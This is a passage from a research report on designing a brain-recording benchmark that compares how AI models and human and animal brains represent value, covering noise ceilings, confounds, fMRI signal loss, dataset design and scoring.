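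A neuron's firing has no fixed relation to value, even within one task. According to *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, the slope of an offer value neuron's response is inversely proportional to the range of values on offer. Suppose a neuron can raise its firing by 20 spikes per second. Each drop of juice then adds five spikes per second if offers run from zero to four drops, but two if they run from zero to ten. Xie and Padoa-Schioppa (2016), in *Neuronal Remapping and Circuit Persistence in Economic Decisions*, found that neurons also switch from encoding one juice to encoding another when the available juices change.

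Researchers could pool encoding-model scores more safely than raw firing rates. They would fit and test a model for each neuron within one session, then average the scores across neurons and laboratories. This would allow for different tasks and ranges of value, but each model would have only one session's trials for fitting and testing.

Sessions in the data that Rouse and colleagues used average about 631 trials. If these neurons were as noisy as the voxels in the earlier example, 631 trials would be enough to capture about 74% of a neuron's repeatable signal with 20 features, but only about 5% with 1,000. Adding more monkeys would make the average score more precise without changing either percentage.

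Rouse and colleagues predicted the monkeys' choices from the activity of their neurons, and did better than chance even when the two pictures were worth the same number of drops. These trials would be especially useful for comparing AI models with the monkeys, because a model can't predict the choice just by picking the larger reward.

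## Why valuation is harder to record than perception

The recordings described so far have different shortcomings, but most of these come from seven obstacles that vision studies avoid or face in a milder form. Most of the obstacles combine more than one kind of limit: limits of principle, which no budget could remove, limits of funding, and limits of design, which a different task would avoid.

### Repeats that aren't repeats

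*Disentangling signal and noise in neural responses through generative modeling* (Kay, Prince and colleagues, 2025) defines the signal in a brain recording as the average response over very many repeats of the same event, and everything else as noise. This definition suits photographs, which experimenters can show repeatedly. In a dataset used by *Neural encoding with unsupervised spiking convolutional neural network*, five people saw each of 50 test images 35 times.

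An offer of juice, by contrast, is worth less to someone who has just drunk a glass of it, and its worth may also change with their mood or with what they have learned about the alternatives. These changes are what valuation experiments are designed to explain, but they count as noise under the definition above. Kay and colleagues acknowledge that noise may reflect mental processes that the experimenter doesn't control.

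The effect on the ceiling can be large. If σ² is 1, the same voxel, with s²/σ² = 0.09, has a signal variance of 0.09. Suppose that half of this variance comes from a signal that is the same at each of three showings, and half from a signal that follows the offer's changing value and varies independently between showings. Each part then has a variance of 0.045. The usual method counts the changing part as noise, which raises the noise variance to 1.045. The average of three showings has a variance of 0.045 + 1.045/3 = 0.393, so the computed ceiling is 0.045/0.393, or 11%.

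A perfect model would predict the offer's value at each showing, so it would also predict what remains of the drifting part after averaging, which is 0.045/3 = 0.015. It would explain 0.060/0.393 of the variance, or 15%, which is 133% of the ceiling. A model that treats the offer's value as fixed would score exactly 100%, so the two models would tie on a benchmark that capped scores at 100%.

Averaging also hides most of the difference between these models. On single showings, the perfect model would explain 8.3% of the variance and the fixed-value model 4.1%, a ratio of two to one. After averaging three showings, the ratio is four to three.

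The figure of one half is an assumption. Real drift is also slower than in this example, because hunger changes over minutes, so responses to consecutive showings would be more similar. A wrong ceiling multiplies every model's score on a voxel by the same factor, so the best model for that voxel stays the same. But it changes how close that model seems to be to the brain, and it can change the overall ranking if some regions drift more than others.

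Responses drift in vision studies too. In the photograph experiment of St-Laurent and colleagues, one participant reported bouts of drowsiness and missed 1,134 of 12,780 responses, while two others missed fewer than 25 each. For the Natural Scenes Dataset, introduced in *A massive 7T fMRI dataset*, Allen and colleagues (2022) asked participants whether they had seen each image before. In several people, nearly the whole cortex responded differently to images they recognised than to new ones. A second showing was therefore not quite equivalent to the first, but the ceiling in visual cortex still averaged 36% with three showings.

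Some drift doesn't make a ceiling useless. In visual cortex, the effect of having seen a picture before is presumably small compared with the effect of the picture itself. In the valuation regions, changes in value could be a large part of the signal. Researchers can address hunger and mood through study design, by controlling hunger and asking participants about their mood. Learning is closer to a fundamental limit, because nobody can discover the same thing for the first time twice. Stories have the same problem, and comparing different listeners instead of repeating the story to one person relies on people responding alike.

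### Rival models that predict nearly the same signal

Even with a good ceiling, rival accounts of valuation can be hard to tell apart because they can predict almost the same brain activity. The learning rule from the beginning of the report shows how close these predictions can be. Suppose two learners, one with a learning rate of 0.2 and the other with a rate of 0.4, both expect 0.5 from a button and then receive the same eight outcomes.

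| Trial | Reward | Prediction error, rate 0.2 | Prediction error, rate 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.68 | −0.82 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.64 | −0.70 |
| 6 | 0 | −0.51 | −0.42 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.45 |

One learner updates twice as fast as the other, but their prediction errors correlate at 0.99. Reward alone correlates with the two learners' errors at 0.99 and 0.96, so a model that used only whether a coin had arrived would explain at least 93% of the variance in either learner's errors.

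Wilson and Niv (2015), in *Is Model Fitting Necessary for Model-Based fMRI?*, worked out the general case. If the odds of reward stay fixed over a long experiment, the prediction errors from learning rates α₁ and α₂ correlate at

ρ = (α₁ + α₂)√((2 − α₁)(2 − α₂)) / (2(α₁ + α₂ − α₁α₂)).

For learning rates of 0.2 and 0.4, the correlation between the two learners' prediction errors is 0.98. Its minimum is about 0.71, when one rate is near 0 and the other is 1. A learner with a rate of 0 never changes its expectation, so its prediction error is the reward minus a constant. Prediction errors in such a task therefore always correlate strongly with reward. As a result, a region that responds only to reward can easily look like one that computes prediction errors.

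Suppose a voxel follows the faster learner's prediction error, with s²/σ² again at 0.09. By a rough calculation, a model with the right learning rate would explain 8.3% of the variance in single trials, and one with a rate of 0.2 would explain 7.9%. A benchmark would need about 1,100 trials for the two fits to differ by two units of log-likelihood. Wilson and Niv note that researchers usually consider any smaller difference "barely worth mentioning".

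Wilson and Niv found the same insensitivity in real scans. In one experiment, 16 people learned about an option that paid 40 cents half the time and nothing otherwise. Wilson and Niv tried learning rates from 0.01 to 1 on activity in the nucleus accumbens, and for most people the fits of the best and worst rates differed by less than two units. A badly chosen learning rate therefore hardly matters to a researcher who only wants to find where prediction errors appear, but the same insensitivity makes it hard to tell which model the brain resembles.

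Changing the task helps somewhat. In a second experiment, 16 people made 300 choices between four options whose payoffs drifted. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex depended much more clearly on the learning rate, with a best value of about 0.36. The signal there was also much stronger, which probably explains part of the improvement. But the assumed learning rate also affected what the region seemed to represent, with prediction errors significant at low rates and values significant at high ones. Wilson and Niv show that payoffs that make prediction errors easier to tell apart tend to make values harder to tell apart.

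*Brain signals of a Surprise-Actor-Critic model* (Liakoni, Lehmann and colleagues, 2022) describes a task designed to separate surprise from reward prediction error. Participants moved between seven images, choosing one of two actions at each, until they reached a goal image. As they played, a computer ran two learning algorithms on their choices to estimate what they expected. It occasionally sent them to an unexpected image that was worth about as much as the expected one. On these moves the prediction error was small but the surprise was large, so activity that tracked surprise could not be tracking reward.

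The separation was only partly successful. In the model that Liakoni and colleagues fitted to people's choices, expectations changed so slowly that prediction error and reward stayed highly correlated. Choices alone couldn't distinguish the seven leading algorithms. The brain scans ruled out three of the five that the researchers then compared, and the last two tied. The method is also limited because surprises have to be rare. About 17% of trials were surprising, or roughly 32 per person, and Liakoni and colleagues point out that with many more, participants would have come to regard the task as random.

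The value of being in a situation usually correlates highly with the value of the best action there. In *Distinct prediction errors in mesostriatal circuits of the human brain mediate learning*, Colas, Pauli and colleagues (2017) separated the two by mixing trials on which people acted with trials on which they only watched. They first ran extensive simulations to find the best version of this design. *Hippocampal pattern separation supports reinforcement learning* describes looking instead for activity that follows the difference between two models' prediction errors. This isolates where the models differ, but the difference may vary little. In the table above, the difference between the two columns has less than 3% of the variance of the second column.

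This obstacle comes mostly from experimental design, and it may be less serious for AI models than these examples suggest. Two large networks can differ in far more ways than two settings of one equation, and a varied task would give those differences more chances to show. But dozens of very different vision models score about the same on recordings of people watching varied videos, so a varied task might not be enough to distinguish the models.

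### Attention, salience, confidence and movement

A person offered something she wants usually looks at it for longer, feels more aroused, is more confident about taking it and reaches for it faster. Each of these changes has its own effect on brain activity, so a network could match that activity without containing anything like value.

The more closely value correlates with another variable, the more trials an experiment needs to measure the effect of value. If their correlation is r, only 1 − r² of the variance in value is independent of the other variable, so the experiment needs about 1/(1 − r²) times as many trials to be as precise as it would be if the two were uncorrelated. That is about a third more trials at a correlation of 0.5, nearly three times as many at 0.8, and about ten times as many at 0.95. At a correlation of 1, as between expected reward and confidence in the mouse steering-wheel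 task, no number of trials can separate their effects.

Balancing gains and losses does not always separate value from salience, taken here as the size of the value, ignoring its sign. Suppose an experimenter offers gains of 1 to 10 dollars and losses of 1 to 10 dollars equally often. Value and salience are then uncorrelated for someone who weighs gains and losses equally. But for someone who weighs losses twice as heavily, the most extreme values are all negative, and value and salience correlate at −0.70. To separate the two as well for this person, the experimenter would need twice as many trials, or a different set of offers for each participant.

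Surprise is similarly hard to separate from value in learning tasks. If someone has learned that a symbol brings a reward 70% of the time, a reward gives a prediction error of 0.3 and no reward gives one of −0.7, so the worse outcome is always the more surprising one. *Spatiotemporal neural characterization of prediction error valence and surprise during reward learning* distinguishes a signal for whether an outcome is better or worse than expected from a signal for how unexpected it is. The 20 participants chose among symbols, and the best symbol changed whenever they had learned which it was, so good outcomes were sometimes surprising too. The researchers recorded fMRI together with electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical activity at the scalp with millisecond timing, to see where and when each signal appeared.

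Confidence, salience and movement are therefore problems of experimental design, but attention is harder to separate from valuation. If looking at an option for longer makes a person more likely to choose it, attention may be part of how she comes to value it. Removing everything that correlates with attention could then remove some of the valuation too, and more funding would not settle which part to keep.

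Vision stimuli are arguably just as confounded. Photographs of beaches are mostly blue and yellow, and pictures of food and faces attract attention. Vision researchers weaken these correlations by using thousands of varied images, and a valuation dataset could do the same with offers. However, confounds are a bigger problem for valuation, because a supposed valuation model that relies on button presses is not modeling valuation at all, whereas color is at least part of vision.

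### Signal loss in the valuation regions

The orbitofrontal cortex lies just above air-filled cavities in the skull. Air and tissue respond differently to a magnetic field, so the field is uneven near the boundary between them. This makes the fMRI signal there decay faster than elsewhere, and much of it may be lost before the scanner measures it.

Suppose the signal decays with a time constant of 45 milliseconds in most of the cortex and 20 milliseconds near the cavities. After 35 milliseconds, 46% of the signal remains in most of the cortex and 17% near the cavities. After 17 milliseconds, 69% and 43% remain. Measuring earlier therefore preserves more of the signal from the orbitofrontal cortex, but it gives changes in blood oxygen less time to affect the signal, which makes the measurement less sensitive elsewhere.

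To get around this, Liakoni and colleagues measured three times after each pulse, at about 17, 35 and 53 milliseconds, added the images together, and tilted the slices by 20 degrees. As a result, each brain image took 2.7 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds in the Natural Scenes Dataset, and left out some upper parts of the frontal and parietal lobes.

Distortions in the magnetic field grow with field strength, so the 7-tesla scanner that improves recordings of visual cortex can make signal loss worse near the orbitofrontal cortex. The brain maps that Allen and colleagues published mark areas where the signal dropped out.

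The midbrain's groups of dopamine neurons are hard to image because they are only a few millimetres across in places, and because heartbeat and breathing disturb the images there. Colas and colleagues used voxels 1.5 millimetres on each side and recorded each participant's pulse and breathing to correct for both. Each voxel had a volume of 3.4 cubic millimetres, compared with about 22.5 in the scans of Liakoni and colleagues. A smaller voxel contains less tissue and produces proportionally less signal, so the sharper image is also much noisier. Even at this resolution, Colas and colleagues say they could not separate the layers of dopamine neurons within the substantia nigra, one of the two main groups.

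Researchers have still found prediction errors in the substantia nigra, and studies of value regularly find signals in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. The loss is therefore partial, and much of it could be reduced by paying for special scanning methods and longer sessions. fMRI cannot, even in principle, record single dopamine neurons, but electrodes can do so in animals. Language researchers face a similar problem, because the front of the temporal lobe, which is important for the meaning of words, also lies near air-filled spaces. Some data is also missing because researchers chose to analyse only the cortex in several of the comparisons with AI models described earlier.

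### Slow trials, small stakes and ethical limits

Viewing a picture takes less time than making a choice. *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex* reports that the Natural Scenes Dataset showed each image for three seconds, with a one-second gap. The mixed-gambles task took about seven seconds per choice, and the participants of Liakoni and colleagues made 188 choices in 20 minutes, or one every 6.4 seconds. Learning tasks can't go much faster, because the brain's responses to the choice and the outcome would become hard to tell apart.

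Longer trials slow data collection by less than a factor of two. At four seconds each, 30,000 trials take 33 hours, and at seven seconds they take 58. If an hour in the scanner costs 500 dollars, the extra 25 hours would cost 12,500 dollars per person. That is expensive for one laboratory but not for a field that already pays for 40 scanning sessions with photographs.

Paying participants properly is also affordable, but the usual method pays out on only one choice, which makes each choice almost worthless. In the mixed-gambles study, only one of the 256 choices counted toward payment. A gamble that pays 28 shekels or costs 7 is worth 10.5 shekels on average if played, so accepting it was worth about 0.04 shekels. If only one choice counted in a dataset of 30,000, accepting the same gamble would be worth 100 times less. Liakoni and colleagues paid a fixed sum plus a small performance bonus,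 and Colas and colleagues paid 40 dollars plus earnings.

Small stakes may matter less than they seem to. Participants know that any trial could be the one that counts, and most fMRI studies of value have found signals with stakes like these. Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex also adjust their firing to the range of values on offer, so a choice over a few drops of juice may use much of the same firing range as a larger choice. Stakes can also be something other than money. In *Subjective value representations during effort, probability and time discounting across adulthood*, Seaman and colleagues (2018) scanned 75 adults as they chose between smaller rewards and larger ones that required more physical effort, were less likely or came later. Their choices had real consequences.

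Researchers can ask people to skip breakfast or put up with mild pain, but they can't create strong motives by starving them, terrifying them or taking their savings. Experiments soften even ordinary losses. In the mixed-gambles study, participants received enough cash beforehand to cover the largest possible loss, so nobody could leave with less money than they came with. Animal experiments allow stronger thirst and hunger, but they also have limits, which few people would want to relax for the sake of a benchmark.

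This ethical limit is as firm as a limit of principle, and it rules out recording some of the most relevant cases. AI alignment is mostly concerned with goals that a system pursues strongly, against resistance, and we may learn little about those from recordings of people choosing between small sums. Researchers can partly get around the limit by studying people who already have strong motives, such as smokers who want a cigarette. Studies of language have the same limit in principle, since nobody tells a participant that a relative has died to record the response. But a sad story can harmlessly evoke some of that grief, whereas it isn't clear that a story about losing money can make someone value money as a real loss would.

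### People who want different things

Two people who look at a photograph of a dog have broadly similar activity in visual cortex. Allen and colleagues found that the pattern of differences between a given visual region's responses to images was consistent across their eight participants. But if two people value a plate of food in opposite ways, averaging their responses would remove most of the value signal and leave the response to seeing the plate.

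How much averaging across people removes depends on what they are offered. People agree fairly closely on the value of gambles for money. On the mixed-gambles grid with gains of 10 to 40 shekels, someone who weighs gains and losses equally and someone who weighs losses four times as heavily as gains assign values that correlate at 0.80. They would accept very different numbers of gambles but rank the gambles in a similar order. For snacks, music or faces, the correlation could be close to zero, so averaging works worst for the goods that best distinguish one person's values from another's.

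Using one average learning rate for everyone can also create false differences between groups. In *Revisiting the importance of model fitting for model-based fMRI*, Katahira and Toyama (2021) simulated 20 patients with a learning rate of 0.2 and 20 healthy people with a rate of 0.4. The simulated brain responses to prediction errors were the same in both groups. When the researchers analysed everyone with a shared rate of 0.3, as several studies of depression have done, the patients seemed to respond less (p = 0.039, a difference of 0.68 standard deviations). When they tested only the part of the prediction error that comes from expected reward, the false difference grew to nearly two standard deviations.

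Wilson and Niv found, reassuringly, that a wrong learning rate barely changes whether a prediction error signal appears. But it can still change which people appear to have a stronger one. In a benchmark, an AI model might likewise seem to match cautious people better than bold ones only because the analysis uses the same settings for everyone, and those settings suit cautious people better.

People also differ in whether they learn the task at all. Colas and colleagues scanned 39 people. Twenty chose correctly significantly more often than chance, averaging 71% accuracy. Another 15 averaged 53%, and four ignored the outcomes. If researchers recruited five such people at random for a deep dataset, the chance that all five would be good learners would be about 4%. Vision datasets rarely have this problem, because almost everyone with normal sight can see what is in a photograph.

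These problems come from study design and are fairly tractable, because researchers already fit encoding models to each person separately. Researchers can also test people outside the scanner first and invite those who learn well, although they would then know less about everyone else. It will remain hard to use one person's data in place of another's. Researchers can check a model of vision, and to some extent of language, against what different brains have in common, but a good model of valuation may need to predict how brains differ.

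### Goals that outlast the session

The goals in these experiments take little time to reach. In the experiment by Liakoni and colleagues, participants reached the goal 54 times in 20 minutes, about once every 22 seconds. A level of the grid games lasted a minute. People's more important goals, such as finishing a degree or raising a child, take years, and nearly all of the relevant activity happens outside a scanner.

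Some experiments involve decisions about the distant future, for example a choice between a smaller sum soon and a larger one in six months. They record the few seconds in which a person decides, but not the months of holding on to a goal while other things compete with it.

fMRI also has trouble with anything that stays constant for long. The scanner's own signal drifts over minutes, so analysts usually remove all fluctuations slower than about two minutes before they do anything else. If someone is determined to win throughout a ten-minute run, most of the steady activity behind that determination will disappear along with the drift. What remains are the moments when something changes, such as a setback or a choice between two routes. For fMRI this is close to a limit of principle. Electrodes can follow slow changes better, though they may shift position over a session, as the probes in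 the mouse recordings did.

Memory research gives the best reason for optimism about recording how people pursue long-term goals. Participants in the Natural Scenes Dataset returned to the scanner 30 to 40 times over about a year. Allen and colleagues report that the participants, as a group, recognised images better than chance at every interval from one second to one year. Regular sessions let the researchers study a process lasting months without recording it continuously. Researchers could follow a goal in the same way if participants were working towards it between sessions.

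Language studies make a similar compromise. A reader's understanding of a novel's last chapter depends on everything before it, but the best-known recordings cover a single chapter or a handful of short stories. They still allow useful comparisons because much of language processing happens within a sentence or a paragraph. It is less clear how much of goal pursuit happens within a minute. A model could predict every small choice people make in short recordings and yet differ completely from them in what it would still be trying to do a month later.

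## What a shared valuation dataset would have to contain

Each of the six cases supplies part of what a shared valuation dataset would need.

| Case | Trials per individual | Goods and costs | Repeats | Valuation regions | Interface for AI models | Held-out data | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-Score and vision recordings | Up to about 30,000 | None | Often 3 to 30 showings | Not scored | Yes | Yes, some of it private | Yes |
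| Mixed gambles | 256 | Money won or lost at even odds | None | Most, with a weak orbitofrontal signal | No | No fixed split | No |
| Two-step task | About 150 | One kind of reward | None | Striatum and medial prefrontal cortex | Text, built by single teams | One block of three, in one study | No |
| Atari-style games | 54 minutes of play | Winning a level | None | Striatum, in one analysis | Built separately by two teams | Two teams, two different splits | No |
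| Mouse steering wheel | About 645 per session | One size of water drop | About 70 per picture | Orbitofrontal cortex and striatum | Only for models that read brain activity | 13 of 139 mice | Published comparison, no AI models |
| Monkey juice choices | Several hundred per session | Two juices at a time | Yes | Orbitofrontal cortex | No | No fixed split | No |

Only Brain-Score has a common interface for AI models, and it has no benchmark on reward. Only the juice experiments make an individual choose between different kinds of goods, and they record from only one brain region. None of the six deliberately changes what an offer is worth while keeping the offer itself the same, although doing so would be the most direct way to separate value from appearance.

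Recruiting more people wouldn't fill these gaps. Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking*, used scans of 170 people, a large group by the standards of the field. But each person thought about only about 23 objects per task. The researchers judged this too few to fit an encoding model, so they used representational similarity, which compares only 253 pairs for 23 objects.

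### What others have asked for

Two published proposals cover part of the list. One of them, *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), recommends recording each person for at least ten hours, and ideally for hundreds of hours if the aim is to improve large AI models. Its roadmap includes data on decisions under uncertainty and on moral and social decisions, as well as preprocessed files in formats that AI researchers can use. It also suggests complex games that involve cooperation and ethical behavior, such as Minecraft, Diplomacy and poker.

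In January 2026, Donoso proposed training AI models on brain data. For valuation, Donoso suggests recording the ventral striatum, the ventromedial prefrontal and orbitofrontal cortex, the amygdala and the insula together with fMRI. The proposal lists novelty, salience, effort, self-control and the person's internal state as variables to control for.

Neither proposal sets out a valuation benchmark. The table shows which parts of the dataset come from the proposals and which are inferred from the six cases.

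| Component | Basis |
|---|---|
| Ten or more hours per person | Mineault and colleagues |
| Files ready for machine learning | Mineault and colleagues |
| Five valuation-related regions recorded together | Donoso |
| Measures of salience, effort and internal state | Donoso |
| Many goods and costs in the same individuals | Inferred from the juice and mouse experiments |
| Fixed offers that repeat, beside learning tasks | Inferred from the mixed gambles and two-step task |
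| A change of worth without a change of picture | Inferred, using a point about satiety from Mineault and colleagues |
| Goals with interruptions | Inferred from the gameplay scans |
| Matched human and animal versions | Inferred from the monkey and mouse recordings |
| Scores on unseen goods, beyond simple baselines | Inferred from all six |

### Fixed offers and learning tasks

The core of the dataset would be a few thousand fixed offers. Pairing 40 goods, in five amounts each, with all 12 combinations of delay, effort and risk would make 2,400 offers. One might be two sips of apple juice now, and another might be 10 dollars in a month in return for squeezing a stiff handle for 20 seconds. The goods should include some that people disagree about, like songs and snacks. The same people have to see the whole range, because one person's exchange rate between juice and money is a poor guide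 to another's.

Researchers could choose some offers because rival models disagree about them, an approach that Mineault and colleagues recommend for benchmarks in general. For example, two versions of the loss-aversion equation might set λ at 1.5 and 2.5. For an even chance of winning 30 dollars or losing 5, they give values of 11.25 and 8.75, so both predict that the person will accept. For an even chance of winning 20 dollars or losing 10, they give 2.5 and −2.5, so the first predicts that the person will accept and the second that they will refuse. The second gamble is therefore the better test of which version fits a person's choices.

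Fixed offers produce few prediction errors, so the same people should also do learning tasks in which payoffs change. These tasks have no true repeats, but researchers could include blocks in which people only watch, and all see the same sequence of outcomes. Agreement between people would then give at least a rough noise ceiling.

One choice in every session should have a real payout, to keep the stakes from becoming negligible. Over 40 sessions of 250 choices each, this gives 40 real payouts, compared with one if the experimenter drew a single choice from the whole dataset.

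### Changing what an offer is worth

Giving someone a food or drink until they have had enough changes its value to them without changing how it looks in a picture. A thirsty person would respond to pictures of apple juice and crisps, drink as much juice as she wanted, and then see the same pictures again.

Suppose that activity in her ventromedial prefrontal cortex averages 1.0 for both pictures beforehand, in arbitrary units, and afterwards averages 0.4 for juice and 0.8 for crisps. Boredom and drift in the scanner's signal should lower both responses by about the same amount. The change specific to juice is therefore

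(1.0 − 0.4) − (1.0 − 0.8) = 0.4.

On another day she would fill up on crisps, to check that the effect follows the food.

Mineault and colleagues point out that many of the brain's rewards are homeostatic, meaning that they shrink as the person gets more and can even become unpleasant. Conventional reinforcement learning instead treats reward as a fixed function of the environment. They add that water stops being rewarding once thirst is gone, while food never quite does, possibly because the body can store fat but not water. Drinks would therefore probably give the clearest test of whether a model captures this change in value. An agent with fixed rewards and no record of what the person has drunk should fail, so the test could help separate models in a field where many tie.

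The test is harder to interpret for a language model, which has no thirst. If a researcher told the model that the person had just drunk half a litre of juice, it would presumably lower its estimate of how strongly she wants more. This would show that the model can represent how thirst affects a person's preferences, but not that it has any state of its own that changes what it pursues.

The dataset should also include direct measures of internal state. Participants can rate their hunger, thirst and mood every few minutes. Donoso suggests measuring eye movements, heart rate, skin conductance and facial muscle activity while people judge an AI model's answers, and the same equipment would work while people make choices. Researchers could give these measures to an AI model as part of the person's history, or use them in a baseline that the model has to beat.

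### Goals that someone interrupts

For goal pursuit, each person could play a game with a goal that takes about ten minutes to reach, such as collecting the ingredients for a recipe from several rooms. At unpredictable moments, the game would block a route, change the reward for finishing, or offer a small prize for abandoning the recipe. Whether and how quickly the player returns to the goal would give some indication of how strongly they hold it. The interruptions would also create the sudden changes needed for fMRI.

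The participant should pass through the same rooms while pursuing different recipes. A jar of honey would then look the same on each visit but be useful on only some, whereas in the Atari-style games, changes in value nearly always came with changes on the screen. She should also work towards a larger prize across all 40 sessions, so that researchers can test whether anything measured in the first week predicts what she is still pursuing in the tenth.

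This kind of task might also reveal rewards that the experimenter didn't provide. Mineault and colleagues suggest working backwards from prediction errors in the brain's reward circuit. Rearranging the temporal-difference rule gives

r = δ + V(current) − γV(next).

Suppose reaching a new room raises a player's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.6, γ is 1, and her brain activity implies a prediction error of 0.3. The implied reward is then r = 0.3 + 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.2, although the game awarded no points. She may have enjoyed finding the room. The calculation needs a prediction error in the same units as V and an independent estimate of V, and fMRI provides neither. Mineault and colleagues caution that signals in this circuit are mixed, change over time and depend on internal state.

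### The same offers for animals

Monkeys, mice and people can all choose between drinks that differ in flavor, amount, delay and effort, whereas the animals can't evaluate an offer of 10 dollars in a month. People in a scanner can receive the drinks through a tube. A shared core of perhaps 200 such drink offers would let researchers test a model on human fMRI and on animal neurons with the same inputs. The animal recordings would add measurements that fMRI can't provide, above all the activity of single dopamine neurons.

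Animals would need extensive training, so their choices may be more habitual than those of people who have read a page of instructions. People should therefore practise the shared offers for several sessions before scanning, and the dataset should include some offers that neither species has practised.

Andre and colleagues have already set a good example for releasing the files. They converted the brain-wide mouse recordings into one standard format for download, with trial times, wheel movements and the animal's posture (taken from video) aligned to the neural activity.

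### Putting the model in the person's place

One record of each trial could serve three kinds of AI model. A text model would read a description of the offer, an image model would see the screen, and a reinforcement-learning agent would receive a list of numbers giving the goods, amounts and costs. For every trial, the scoring software would:

1. give the model the person's offers, choices and outcomes so far;
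2. present the next offer, then record the model's internal activity and the probability it assigns to each option;
3. replace the model's choice with the person's, and pass on the outcome the person received.

This forced replay keeps the model and the person on the same trial even when the model would have chosen differently. Researchers have used it in two of the six cases, with transcripts of the two-step task and with frames from each player's own games. It suits Q-learning agents such as DDQN, which can learn from actions that someone else chose. Agents that learn by strengthening their own successful actions would need a correction for replayed actions they didn't choose.

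The benchmark would also have to fix the wording of the prompt, because different prompts changed the scores on the gameplay scans several-fold. Ismayilzada and colleagues gave language models the same instructions as the participants, which seems a sensible default. They also measured each model's activity before and after it wrote an answer. A valuation benchmark should use the activity from just before the choice, so that it doesn't include an answer the model has already given.

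Forced replay is seriously limited because it only requires a language model to represent what another person wants, which the model could do well without pursuing any of it. Researchers should therefore also let the model make its own choices and test whether the units that best predict human brain activity affect them. If silencing those units left the choices unchanged, a high brain score would be poor evidence about the model's goals.

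All of this could be done on Brain-Score, an existing platform that accepts contributions from anyone and aims to adopt as many of the field's experimental benchmarks as possible. Its interface would need to pass a model the outcomes of earlier choices, which was never necessary with photographs.

### What should earn credit

A model should get credit only for brain activity that simpler features can't predict. The baseline would include what was on the screen, which button the person pressed, how long she took, where she looked and how large the stakes were. Let R²(base) be the share of variance that these features explain in held-out trials, R²(both) the share after adding the AI model's activity, and C the noise ceiling. The score would be

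(R²(both) − R²(base)) / (C − R²(base)).

If the baseline explains 0.10, the baseline and the AI model together explain 0.13, and the ceiling is 0.21, the score is (0.13 − 0.10)/(0.21 − 0.10), or 27%. The AI model alone might explain 0.12, which would give a score of 0.12/0.21, or 57%, if the baseline were ignored.

Oota and colleagues used this kind of subtraction on the gameplay scans to compare a prompt about actions with a prompt about reasoning. For the vision-language model, the two prompts shared 78% of the variance they explained together, so most of what each predicted was also predicted by the other. For the action model, the share unique to the reasoning prompt was −8%. A share can be negative because extra features can make predictions on new data worse. A benchmark should publish negative scores unchanged, since raising them to zero would give useless models a slightly positive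 average score.

A baseline that includes eye movements could also remove some real valuation signal, because attention may be part of valuation. The benchmark should therefore include each model's score with and without the baseline.

A control task would help more than any statistical correction. Ismayilzada and colleagues compared thinking of creative uses for an object with naming its typical properties, using similar instructions for both. For valuation, people could see the usual offers but judge which item is heavier. A network that predicts orbitofrontal activity equally well in both tasks is probably matching the items and not what they are worth to the person. (Some valuation may happen automatically, so the score need not fall to zero.)

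The hardest test would use unseen goods. Researchers could fit the encoding model on drinks and money and test it on snacks and songs, or fit it on delays and test it on effort. The model should still predict brain responses reasonably well if the network has something like a common scale of value, but poorly if the network merely distinguishes juice from money.

The software should also select the layer using only the training data. Oota and colleagues report the layer with the best held-out score, and they say this makes their peak values slightly too high.

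Scores for choices and for brain activity should stay in separate columns, since a combined ranking could hide a poor match to the brain. The choice score could be the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the option the person chose. Lower scores are better. A model that gives each of two options a probability of 50% scores 0.69, and one that always gives the chosen option 80% scores 0.22.

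Outsiders can see only a closed model's outputs, so they could score it only in the choice column, not on its inner workings. Ismayilzada and colleagues measured brain alignment in openly available models and used Google's closed Gemini 3 Flash only to grade answers. A closed model's developer could run the scoring code itself and report the result, but other researchers would then have to trust the developer or an independent evaluator with access.

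### What 40 sessions would buy

Forty sessions of 50 minutes each give 120,000 seconds of recording per person. That is enough for 30,000 trials at four seconds each, the trial length in the Natural Scenes Dataset. But a choice trial should take about 12 seconds, to leave time between the offer, the response and the outcome, so the same sessions would hold 10,000 trials, or about 3,300 offers shown three times each.

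Showing every offer three times may not be the best use of them. The large macaque dataset described earlier showed most pictures without heavy repetition and a small test set 30 times. Copying that design, one person's sessions might look like this:

| Part | Sessions | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed offers | 18 | 3,500 offers once, and 100 test offers ten times |
| Control judgements on the same items | 4 | 1,000 trials |
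| Before and after eating or drinking | 6 | 1,500 trials |
| Learning tasks | 6 | 1,500 trials |
| Goals with interruptions | 6 | 5 hours |

At the signal-to-noise ratio used earlier (0.09), if each test offer were shown ten times, a model could explain at most 47% of the variance. An encoding model with 1,000 features, trained on the 3,500 training offers, could capture about 24% of a voxel's repeatable signal, up from 2% for the mixed gambles. With 100 features, it could capture about 76%.

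These figures are probably optimistic for the valuation regions. If the ratio in those regions were 0.03, the same training offers would capture about 10% with 1,000 features and 51% with 100. Researchers would still have to compress a large network's activity, but much less than with any existing dataset on reward.

If each session took 75 minutes of scanner time at 500 dollars an hour, scanning one person would cost 25,000 dollars and scanning eight would cost 200,000, not including staff, payments and the animal experiments. Eight people can't represent humanity's values, so several thousand more should make the same choices online. The brain recordings would test how well models match the brain, and the online choices would show whether the eight are unusual. Donoso cites two studies in which recordings from six or eight people were enough to improve a model, but both concerned language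 or sound.

### The case for collecting only choices

The strongest reason not to build such a dataset is that choices are much cheaper to record than brain activity. Mineault and colleagues agree, and say researchers must first show that neural data provide either more information per dollar than behavioral data or information that behavioral data can't provide.

Brain data is an expensive way to learn what people value. Someone choosing between two options online every four seconds makes 900 choices an hour, each worth at most one bit of information. At 15 dollars an hour, that is up to 60 bits per dollar. To match that, an hour in a scanner at 500 dollars would have to reveal 30,000 bits about what a person values, or 8.3 bits per second. The best fMRI result in the survey by Mineault and colleagues was about 7 bits per second, but that was for decoding text, and the rate for value is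 surely far lower. Comparisons across such different tasks are rough, as they note, but this gap is large. Asking people or watching what they choose is a better approach for anyone who only wants to know what they prefer, and Psych-101 already contains more than ten million choices.

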